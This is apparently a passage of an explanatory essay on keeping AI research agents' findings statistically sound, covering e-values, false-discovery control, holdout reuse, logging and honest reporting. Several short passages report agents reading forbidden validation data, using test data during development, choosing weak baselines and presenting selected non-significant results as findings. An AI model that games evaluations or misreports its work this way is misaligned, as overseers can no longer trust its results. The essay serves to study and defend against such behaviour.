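E-values can be multiplied if, under the null hypothesis, each has an average of at most 1 given everything that happened before. The agent may then stop at any time, because if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the running product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains this result, called Ville's inequality. According to *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026), companies already use tests of this kind to monitor experiments and decide on software releases.

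Each batch must contain new data. Suppose that under the null hypothesis an e-value is 5 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, so its average is 1. If an agent computes it twice from the same data and multiplies the results, the product is 25 with probability 0.2, and the false positive rate is 20% at any rejection threshold up to 25.

A researcher can convert a p-value into an e-value with the formula 1 / (2√p). For example, p-values of 0.01, 0.39 and 0.0025 become e-values of 5, 0.8 and 10. Conversion makes a single test stricter, because an e-value of 20 requires a p-value of 0.000625.

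### POPPER

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system on this principle and named it POPPER after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by trying to refute its claims. The user supplies a hypothesis in plain language, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2", and POPPER repeats four steps:

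1. A design agent proposes a measurable consequence of the hypothesis and a test that could fail to find it. It sees the column names of the available datasets but none of the data.
2. A language model checks that the consequence really follows from the hypothesis, and rejects the test if it does not.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis and returns a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies it into the running total. It accepts the hypothesis if the total reaches 10, the threshold for a 10% test, and otherwise continues until its budget of tests runs out.

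For ZAP70, a test of protein interactions gave a p-value of 1, which halved the total from 1 to 0.5. A test of gene expression gave 0.0088 and raised the total to 2.67. A third test produced no p-value, and a test of rare genetic variants gave 0.00047, for a final total of 30.78. These totals imply that POPPER treated the missing p-value as 1, which is the cautious choice.

Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the columns of each dataset, which removes any real relationship between them. The table shows how often versions of POPPER accepted false hypotheses and how often they accepted true ones. The target rate for accepting false hypotheses was 10%. DiscoveryBench contains hypotheses from published studies in six fields, and the Interleukin-2 hypotheses concern gene regulation. The language model was Claude Sonnet 3.5 in every row except the last.

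| Version | False accepted, DiscoveryBench | False accepted, Interleukin-2 | True accepted, DiscoveryBench | True accepted, Interleukin-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 64% | 58% |
| Without the check in step 2 | 13.4% | 34.0% | 61% | 90% |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 74% | 80% |
| POPPER with Claude Haiku 3.5 | 23.0% | 78.0% | 84% | 84% |

Fisher's method assumes that the p-values it combines are independent and that the agent did not choose when to stop. The last row shows that the mathematics cannot compensate for a weak model that designs irrelevant tests or computes wrong p-values. Even with the stronger model, the checker rated 85% of a sample of proposed tests as strongly implied by the hypothesis, while human raters passed 77%.

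Nine computational biologists who did the Interleukin-2 task had error rates and power similar to POPPER's, although the sample was small. POPPER was 9.7 times as fast.

The proof also assumes that the agents' training was independent of the data. POPPER used public databases that many published papers describe, so a language model's training data may already indicate which tests will succeed. Shuffled columns cannot reveal this problem, because nobody has published results about them. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) objects more broadly to agents that only analyse existing data. It argues that they mostly rearrange hypotheses the data already seem to support, and that a flaw in how the data arose remains in every analysis they try.

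POPPER limits the chance of accepting a false hypothesis, but only for one hypothesis at a time. If it tested 1,000 hypotheses, 50 of them true, it would accept about 32 true ones and up to 95 false ones, so about three quarters of its findings could be false. Huang and colleagues leave controlling the false discovery rate to future work.

### Automated behaviour testing of AI models

The e-BH procedure, an e-value version of Benjamini–Hochberg, closes this gap. It sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and reports the top k, where k is the largest number for which the k-th e-value is at least K / (0.05 × k), and K is the number of hypotheses. Among ten hypotheses, five findings would each need an e-value of at least 40, the same as the total in the betting example. POPPER would have to keep testing after its total reached 10, because a longer list of hypotheses requires much larger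 e-values.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang et al., 2026) applied e-BH to agents that look for patterns in another AI model's behaviour. An agent might claim that an image generator draws too many orange cats, or that a chatbot writes longer recipes in French than in English. Existing methods that rely on the agent's judgement had false discovery rates of roughly 40% to 95%.

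The researchers then gave these agents half of their queries to find patterns, used the other half to test those patterns on new outputs, and applied e-BH. The FDR fell to around the 10% target, but the number of true discoveries fell by 36% on average.

Part of that loss arises because e-BH needs a maximum number of hypotheses in advance. If a researcher allows for 1,000 and the agent tests 200, every e-value has to be five times as large as it would with a maximum of 200. The researchers' own method, DISCO, uses the number that the agent tested. To limit how much the evidence influences this number, DISCO shows the agent only a rough band for each e-value and stops querying a hypothesis once its e-value reaches 50 or after a fixed number of rounds.

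DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with a guarantee, at the same 10% target. Nobody has a list of a model's real behaviours, so the researchers estimated these rates by trying to replicate each finding with 100 new queries. A replicated finding may still depend on how the agent worded its prompts.

### A budget that the agent cannot bypass

Software packages for online FDR control exist, but an agent can fail to call them or ignore their results. In Sargsyan's architecture, only the program that runs the agent can test a hypothesis, and it updates the LORD budget with every test. It also supplies the statistical test and the validation data, so the agent writes only the code to improve the model.

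Sargsyan tested whether agents could reach the validation data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 optimisation programs under each of several conditions, and every prompt gave the location of the validation file. When the prompt rewarded only validation accuracy and told the model to load any test data it could find, every working program read the file. When the programs ran in a sandbox without the file, none could read it. Programs written under an ordinary prompt never tried to read it. The main system does not yet use this sandbox, and a sandbox cannot hide public data available through a software library.

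The architecture also cannot detect a weak baseline. If the agent compares its new model with a deliberately poor one, the improvement is real and the test is valid, but the finding is worthless.

### Adopting new models and self-generated updates

Guo's system, which appeared in October 2026, uses e-values to decide whether a search should adopt a candidate. It fixes the candidate before computing an e-value for the candidate's improvement in each of several environments, such as clean and noisy data, and takes the smallest. If the candidate fails to improve in some environment, the e-value for that environment averages at most 1, so the smallest, which cannot exceed it, also averages at most 1. An online controller called e-LOND sets the threshold for adoption, which becomes easier to reach as the search adopts more candidates.

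In 5,000 simulated searches, some changes raised the score on development data but lowered it on a second set. A version that applied e-LOND only to the development data had a false discovery rate (FDR) of 62%, because it controlled errors only about whether changes improved the development score. Guo's full system made no false adoptions, but it detected only 25% of the real improvements, compared with 46% for the development-only version.

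Correcting across candidates was just as necessary. When Guo tested each candidate validly but did not correct for the number of candidates, 99.9% of searches with no real improvements to find had made a false adoption by the 500th candidate. On identical evidence, the e-LOND controller found 62% of the real improvements and the newer e-LORD controller found 89%, both with an FDR far below 1%.

Lonkar's November 2026 proposal concerns agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory or tools. It limits the family-wise error rate, which makes sense when one harmful update could stay in a deployed system. The method uses a new sample for every candidate, as described earlier, and gives candidate j a share of the 5% error budget proportional to 1/j². The count continues after a rejection or rollback, because restarting it would give the agent a new budget each time.

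Lonkar also allows for a biased evaluator, such as a language model that prefers a certain writing style. The test uses a separate sample to measure how far the evaluator's scores differ from those of a trusted procedure, then subtracts an upper limit on that difference. In simulations where harmful updates lowered performance by 0.10 but the evaluator overrated them by 0.25, a test without this correction accepted a harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 runs, while the corrected test accepted none.

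The corrected test needs a lot of data. To be almost sure of accepting an update that exceeds the required improvement by 0.10, Lonkar's cautious formula requires 84,564 cases per measure for the first candidate and 231,929 for the hundredth. The correction also fails if the two samples differ. When the evaluator's bias was 0.25 in the audit but only 0.05 in the calibration sample, the test accepted a harmful update in all 3,000 runs. Lonkar has not tested the method on a real agent.

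### Invalid p-values and dependent tests

Error budgets cannot correct wrong p-values. Sargsyan compared two tests on data with no real difference between models. A t-test on cross-validation results, which treats overlapping parts of the data as independent, was significant 37% of the time at the 5% level. A permutation test on separate held-out cases was significant 4.9% of the time. In a small case study of five proposed improvements to a classifier, the t-test gave three of them p-values below 0.0001, low enough to pass even LORD's strict thresholds. The permutation test gave those three improvements p-values between 0.125 and 1.

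A valid test can also be too coarse to reach the required threshold. A permutation test with 20,000 shuffles cannot give a p-value below about 0.00005. With the settings of that case study, LORD's threshold falls below this value by the 21st test if there have been no discoveries, and after that no effect, however large, could pass.

The p-values must also stay valid when earlier results shape later hypotheses. Sargsyan therefore tests each hypothesis on a separate part of the validation data. With 100,000 cases and 2,000 hypotheses, each part has only 50 cases. REUSE, described earlier, limits what the agent learns from each test, so it does not have to divide the data.

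P-values that are each valid can still depend on one another. Robertson and colleagues describe three situations. A/B tests on separate groups of users give independent p-values, drug trials that share a control group give p-values with a known positive dependence, and researchers who query one public database get p-values with an unknown dependence. The dependence is also unknown when agents test many hypotheses on one dataset.

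Benjamini–Hochberg remains valid for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. Under arbitrary dependence, its FDR can be as high as 5% × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m), which is 15% for ten tests and 37% for 1,000. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) proves that both online methods remain valid under positive dependence between nearby tests. The e-BH procedure allows any dependence between hypotheses but can have less power. If we convert the ten p-values from the first example to e-values, the largest is 15.8, and e-BH makes no discoveries.

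e-BH does not correct for dependence between cases within a single test. Guo simulated tests of a candidate that offered no real improvement, using strongly correlated cases. Treating each case as new evidence pushed the e-value over the threshold in 73% of trials, while combining each group of related cases into one observation reduced this to 1.3%.

### One unlogged round of exploration

All these methods assume that the pipeline counts every test. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that typical pipelines do not record the comparisons an agent discards.

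Suppose an agent explores 2,000 hypotheses on a dataset, and none of them is true. About 20 will have p-values below 0.01. The agent drops the rest as unpromising and submits these 20 to the pipeline, which computes the same p-values on the same data and applies Benjamini–Hochberg at a 5% false discovery rate (FDR). The procedure accepts all 20 if the largest p-value is at most 0.05, and here it is about 0.01. The pipeline therefore records 20 tests and a 5% FDR, although every finding is false. If it had corrected for all 2,000 tests, it would have reported nothing in at least 95% of such runs, assuming independent tests.

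An online method would report fewer of the 20 because its early thresholds are stricter, but its guarantee doesn't hold either. A null p-value that reached the pipeline only because it was below 0.01 is 100 times as likely as it should be to fall below any smaller threshold. E-values don't help either, because the largest of many e-values can average far more than 1.

The pipeline could instead test the 20 hypotheses on data it did not use for exploration. About one of them would have a p-value below 0.05, and Benjamini–Hochberg would report no findings in at least 95% of runs. As with any holdout test, this would not require a log of the first 2,000 tests.

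## What can an automated discovery pipeline report honestly?

An honest report claims no more than the evidence supports and gives readers enough information to check each claim against that evidence. A report that claims more can mislead readers even if the pipeline logged every test and corrected every p-value.

Suppose a clinic wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments. It has one record for each of 13,000 patients and sets aside 2,000 at random. An agent builds 1,200 candidate models in three runs, sees each one's score on 1,000 validation cases, and picks the one with the highest score. The table gives the strongest sentence that this clinic, or a pipeline with other evidence, could honestly write.

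| Evidence | Strongest sentence | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Search-sample score only | "The best of 1,200 candidates scored 85.5% on the cases that guided the search." | No guarantee for new patients |
| Single-use holdout | "The model is 82.0% accurate for patients like these (95% interval 80.3% to 83.7%)." | Independent holdout, no leakage, model fixed before scoring |
| Reused holdout with limited feedback | "The seventh improvement scored 82% on 5,000 reused cases, and its true accuracy is within 4.7 points of that." | Yes-or-no feedback only, limits of 50 candidates and 7 improvements fixed beforehand, no other search on the same holdout |
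| Corrected p-value | "Without a real association, about 3% of the datasets that lead this agent to this analysis would give so strong a result." | Prompt fixed before anyone saw results, the same selection behaviour on subsamples and full data, correct code |
| Controlled list of findings | "We used a procedure whose lists contain at most 5% false findings on average." | Valid p-values, a count of every test, a kind of dependence the procedure allows |
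| Fresh replication | "The model also beat the baseline on 3,000 later patients at a second clinic." | Analysis fixed before the new data, a large enough sample, a report of every replication attempt |

A replication needs new data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats rerunning the same analysis on the same data as a minimum that is not enough on its own. Here, a rerun would reproduce the same lucky 85.5%.

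Data from a second clinic would not show why patients miss appointments either. If the clinic suspects that long waits are the cause, it could shorten the wait for a random half of its patients.

### Checks that limit what an agent can claim

Some systems use code to decide which claims an agent may make. *CONFIRM* (2026) does this for brain-imaging research. A language model writes the analysis plan, the system freezes it before computing any statistic, and five checks test the result. The reporting standard, chosen before anyone sees the results, determines which checks a claim must pass, and only the Full standard lets a report call a claim confirmed. If a claim fails a required check, the system withholds it, but the model may propose a revised analysis of the same question. Each revision tested on the same holdout uses that data again, so the report should state how many such revisions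 there were.

*OmniScientist* (2026), an AI system that carries out studies and writes them up, runs similar checks on its own drafts. In 36 runs, two thirds of the rejections concerned the selection of results. Typically, the agent had run many analyses and the draft presented a non-significant one as a finding. Only one rejection concerned a number with no traceable source.

Meta's A/B testing agent fills in a fixed report template. Daley and colleagues release a report only if every section has content and every table and figure links to the output of an analysis tool. When the same agent answered forum questions without a template, its answers were noticeably less accurate.

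A traceable number can still come from a weak analysis. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) scored four coding agents on open-ended research. They earned 78% to 81% of the available points for evidence a reader could trace, but only 11% to 16% for control tests, such as checking whether the analysis also finds a pattern in data that contain none.

### What readers need to know

A log, or a sealed evaluator that scores candidates without showing anyone the data, can enforce some disclosures. Readers have to trust the researcher for the rest.

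| Disclosure | What an evaluator or log can enforce | What rests on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates and runs | Automatic count of every scored candidate | No searches on another computer or account |
| Feedback the agent saw | Only the permitted replies | No hints from the researcher |
| Number of holdout scorings | Automatic count, or a limit of one | No second copy of the holdout |
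| How the researcher split the data | Published script, random seed and file hashes | Nobody looked at the data before the split |
| Model version and training cut-off | Version recorded with each call to the model | The provider's stated cut-off |
| Prompts and human edits | Dated record of every change | No earlier trials outside the log |
| Discarded results | A log that nobody can overwrite | Ideas dropped before the agent ran any code |

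Vaccaro adds choices that researchers easily forget, such as how often a program retries a failed request and how it reads an unclear answer.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) gives an example of a detailed log. Its agent committed plans before running the experiments that used them. The log records every human input, every language model call with its cost, and each claim with its evidence and a note on whether it is exploratory. One command regenerates the reported numbers without calling an AI. The agent was instructed not to read earlier runs, but no access control blocked those folders.

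Readers also need to know about runs that the report leaves out. *Infinity Machine* (2026), a study of a self-improving research agent, lists every discovery session with its configuration and spending. It also states that it reports only one sequence of sessions per problem and that a rerun would produce different proposals. Without such a statement, a researcher could run ten searches and publish a complete, accurate log of only the one that happened to do best.

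Few people can read a full log, but another agent can search it. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) recorded every step of their research agent's work and gave separate audit agents access to the records. One audit found that the research agent had used test data while developing a model. The researchers located the round where this happened, restored an earlier state, tightened the sandbox and reran the affected work. In a separate test with deliberately inserted errors, reported findings were nine times as likely to match one when people had an audit agent as when they had only the paper and code.

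### Two reports of the same search

On the clinic's 2,000 held-out patients, the winning model was right about 1,640 and a simple baseline, logistic regression, about 1,610. Only the winner was right about 110 patients, and only the baseline about 80. The clinic could report this search in two ways:

| Subject | Misleading report | Honest report |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "The model is 85.5% accurate (95% interval 83.3% to 87.7%)." | "The model was right about 82.0% of 2,000 held-out patients (80.3% to 83.7%). It scored 85.5% on the cases that guided the search." |
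| Baseline | "It beats logistic regression by 5.5 points (p < 0.0001)." | "It beat logistic regression by 1.5 points on the same held-out patients (0.2 to 2.8)." |
| Search | "We developed the model with an AI agent." | "The agent tried 1,200 candidates in three runs and saw each validation score. We scored only the overall winner on the holdout, once." |
| Human edits | No mention | "We changed the prompt twice after reading validation scores, and never after the holdout score." |
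| Robustness | "The lead holds in five alternative analyses." | "We listed 12 alternative analyses beforehand. The lead held in 8." |
| Scope | "Clinics can use the model to plan their schedules." | "All patients attended one clinic. We have not tested the model elsewhere." |
| Explanation | "Long waits make patients miss appointments." | "The model relies on waiting time. We have not tested whether shorter waits would help." |

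The misleading report contains no invented numbers. A reviewer who ran the winning model on the validation cases would get 85.5% again, and the five favourable analyses were really run. But the report's accuracy interval excludes the 82.0% that the model achieved on new patients, and its lead over the baseline is nearly four times as large as the lead on the holdout.

### Stricter critical values

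Careful readers can rarely detect a search that a report does not describe. In the immigration experiment by Miao and colleagues, 86% of the agents' reports passed an AI review of their methods and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts, although the reports reached opposing conclusions.

Readers can instead demand stronger results. McCloskey and Michaillat (2026), in *Critical Values Robust to P-Hacking*, calculate how much stronger. They model a researcher who collects one dataset after another, tests each and stops at the first significant result. A deadline, such as the end of a grant, may come first. Let γ be the probability that the researcher completes another attempt before the deadline, and s the threshold for each p-value. If there is no effect and the researcher completes at least one test, the chance of eventually reporting a significant result is

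s / [1 − γ(1 − s)]

Setting this equal to the intended error rate α gives the threshold

s = α(1 − γ) / (1 − αγ)

The formula accounts for researchers searching longer when the threshold is stricter. Using evidence from medical research, McCloskey and Michaillat propose a simple rule of using one fifth of the usual significance level. A 5% test then requires a p-value of 0.01, or a z-score of about 2.57 instead of 1.96. This corresponds to a γ of about 0.81, or time for about five attempts on average. At the ordinary threshold, a researcher with that much time would report a false effect about 22% of the time.

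AI agents can make far more attempts. With time for 1,000 on average, γ is 0.999, and a p-value threshold of 0.01 would let through a false effect 91% of the time. Keeping that rate to 5% would require a threshold of about 0.00005. These figures assume a new dataset for each attempt. Attempts on one dataset resemble one another, which reduces the error rate, and McCloskey and Michaillat show that their threshold remains safe when this happens. Still, one fifth of the usual threshold is too lenient for an open-ended agent search. In the simulated employment trials, GPT-6-Luna's typical p-value needed a correction by a factor of 19.

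### Editorial screening

Journals often ask authors for robustness checks, which repeat an analysis with different choices. In *Editorial Screening When Science Is Cheap* (2026), Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres argue that a fixed number of checks loses its value when agents can run them with little effort. Sekeres gives a simple model of the problem in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*.

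Suppose a journal requires five favourable checks, and each check favours a true hypothesis 80% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. If the checks are independent, a researcher who can run ten checks on a false hypothesis has about a 0.006% chance of finding at least five favourable ones. The chance rises to 56% with 100 checks and 97% with 200. An editor who gave the hypothesis even odds and knows that the researcher could run 200 checks should therefore raise its probability only to 51% after seeing five favourable checks.

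*Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, dyb's blog summary of a working paper by Fishman and Sekeres, reports their estimate that an agent runs checks about 172 times faster than a human. Their agent reproduced a baseline analysis in 14 minutes, while the fastest human reanalysis took 40 hours. At that speed, keeping the false discovery rate at 5% would require about 7,000 checks per paper instead of 50. They use this number to show that counting checks no longer works. They also find that a stricter p-value threshold alone mostly leads researchers to search longer.

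They propose instead that researchers commit to a machine-readable list of all reasonable analyses before seeing any results. An editor can then choose checks from the list at random. In the example above, one favourable check chosen this way raises the probability from 50% to 94%.

This result assumes that the checks are independent, which Sekeres calls an intentionally strong assumption. If a chance pattern in the data appears in most reasonable analyses, random checks will confirm it too. Authors can also choose their hypothesis after searching. If 1% of false hypotheses would pass an audit, an agent that screens 500 false hypotheses has a 99% chance of finding at least one that passes.

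Readers can also run alternative analyses if the data and code are public. Ten assessments in *When AI Analysts Disagree* cost between $28 and $96 each. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used agents to examine 324 papers. In 42% of cases, the papers did not discuss the choices that the agents identified as most threatening to the claim. On average, only 25% of the alternative analyses supported the published claim, but the agents could reproduce only 42% of the main estimates. For the claims they could reproduce, an average of 41% of the alternative analyses supported the claim.

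### Reporting standards

*Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), a discussion among journal editors, notes that journals differ widely in which uses of AI they allow and what authors must disclose. Meiklejohn reports in *Science at LLM Speed* that the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference before normal review. Invented references are a much simpler problem than hidden searches, because reviewers can look up a reference, but a paper may contain no sign of a hidden search.

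Several guidelines go further:

- *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends publishing all exchanges between people and the agent, with a separate record of the tools the agent used.
- *GUEST* (2026), which covers literature reviews, requires the exact model version, its settings and the date of the experiment.
- *Autonomous Research Agents* proposes a checklist with a minimum standard of evidence for each item. A selected transcript or a screenshot does not count as a record of a run. Of the 24 systems it surveyed, 88% stated where humans had intervened.

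These guidelines help only if journals enforce them. Automated referees can do some technical checks, and *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) reports that one of them, Refine, announced partnerships in August 2026. But such checks would rarely reveal an undisclosed search.

### Cost, privacy and lost exploration

Reviewers need time to read disclosures. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) models journals that require more material to tell strong researchers from weak ones. As AI reduces the effort of writing, weak researchers can meet the same requirements more easily, while every addition still takes reviewers' time. Machine-readable records can reduce the time reviewers need. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, published one row per run and a program that checks every count in the paper against those records. It left out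 43 GB of full logs, so readers can check the counts but cannot reconstruct every run.

Some data must remain private. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) released its code and prompts, but the analysis used a university's internal grant records, so nobody outside the university can reproduce it. Researchers can replace names and confidential code in logs with marked placeholders, as the software-engineering guidelines require. The number of candidates, the feedback rule and the number of holdout scorings contain no personal information, and an outside organisation could keep the holdout and certify those figures.

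Strict checks may also leave agents less time to explore. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) compared eight agents that had to verify their work with eight that did not. All eight agents that had to verify their work recalculated their main numbers from saved data, compared with one of the others. They showed 10 exploratory behaviours, such as trying to disprove their own claims, while the other agents showed 17. The study treats this difference as only suggestive. It found no improvement in the agents' conclusions, but it had almost no power to detect an improvement because almost all the agents named the same material.

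An evaluator that logs automatically takes none of the agent's time, and a separate verification budget would protect time for exploration. Daley and colleagues let their agent look at anything while debugging an experiment, but they base product launch decisions on measures and a duration fixed in advance.
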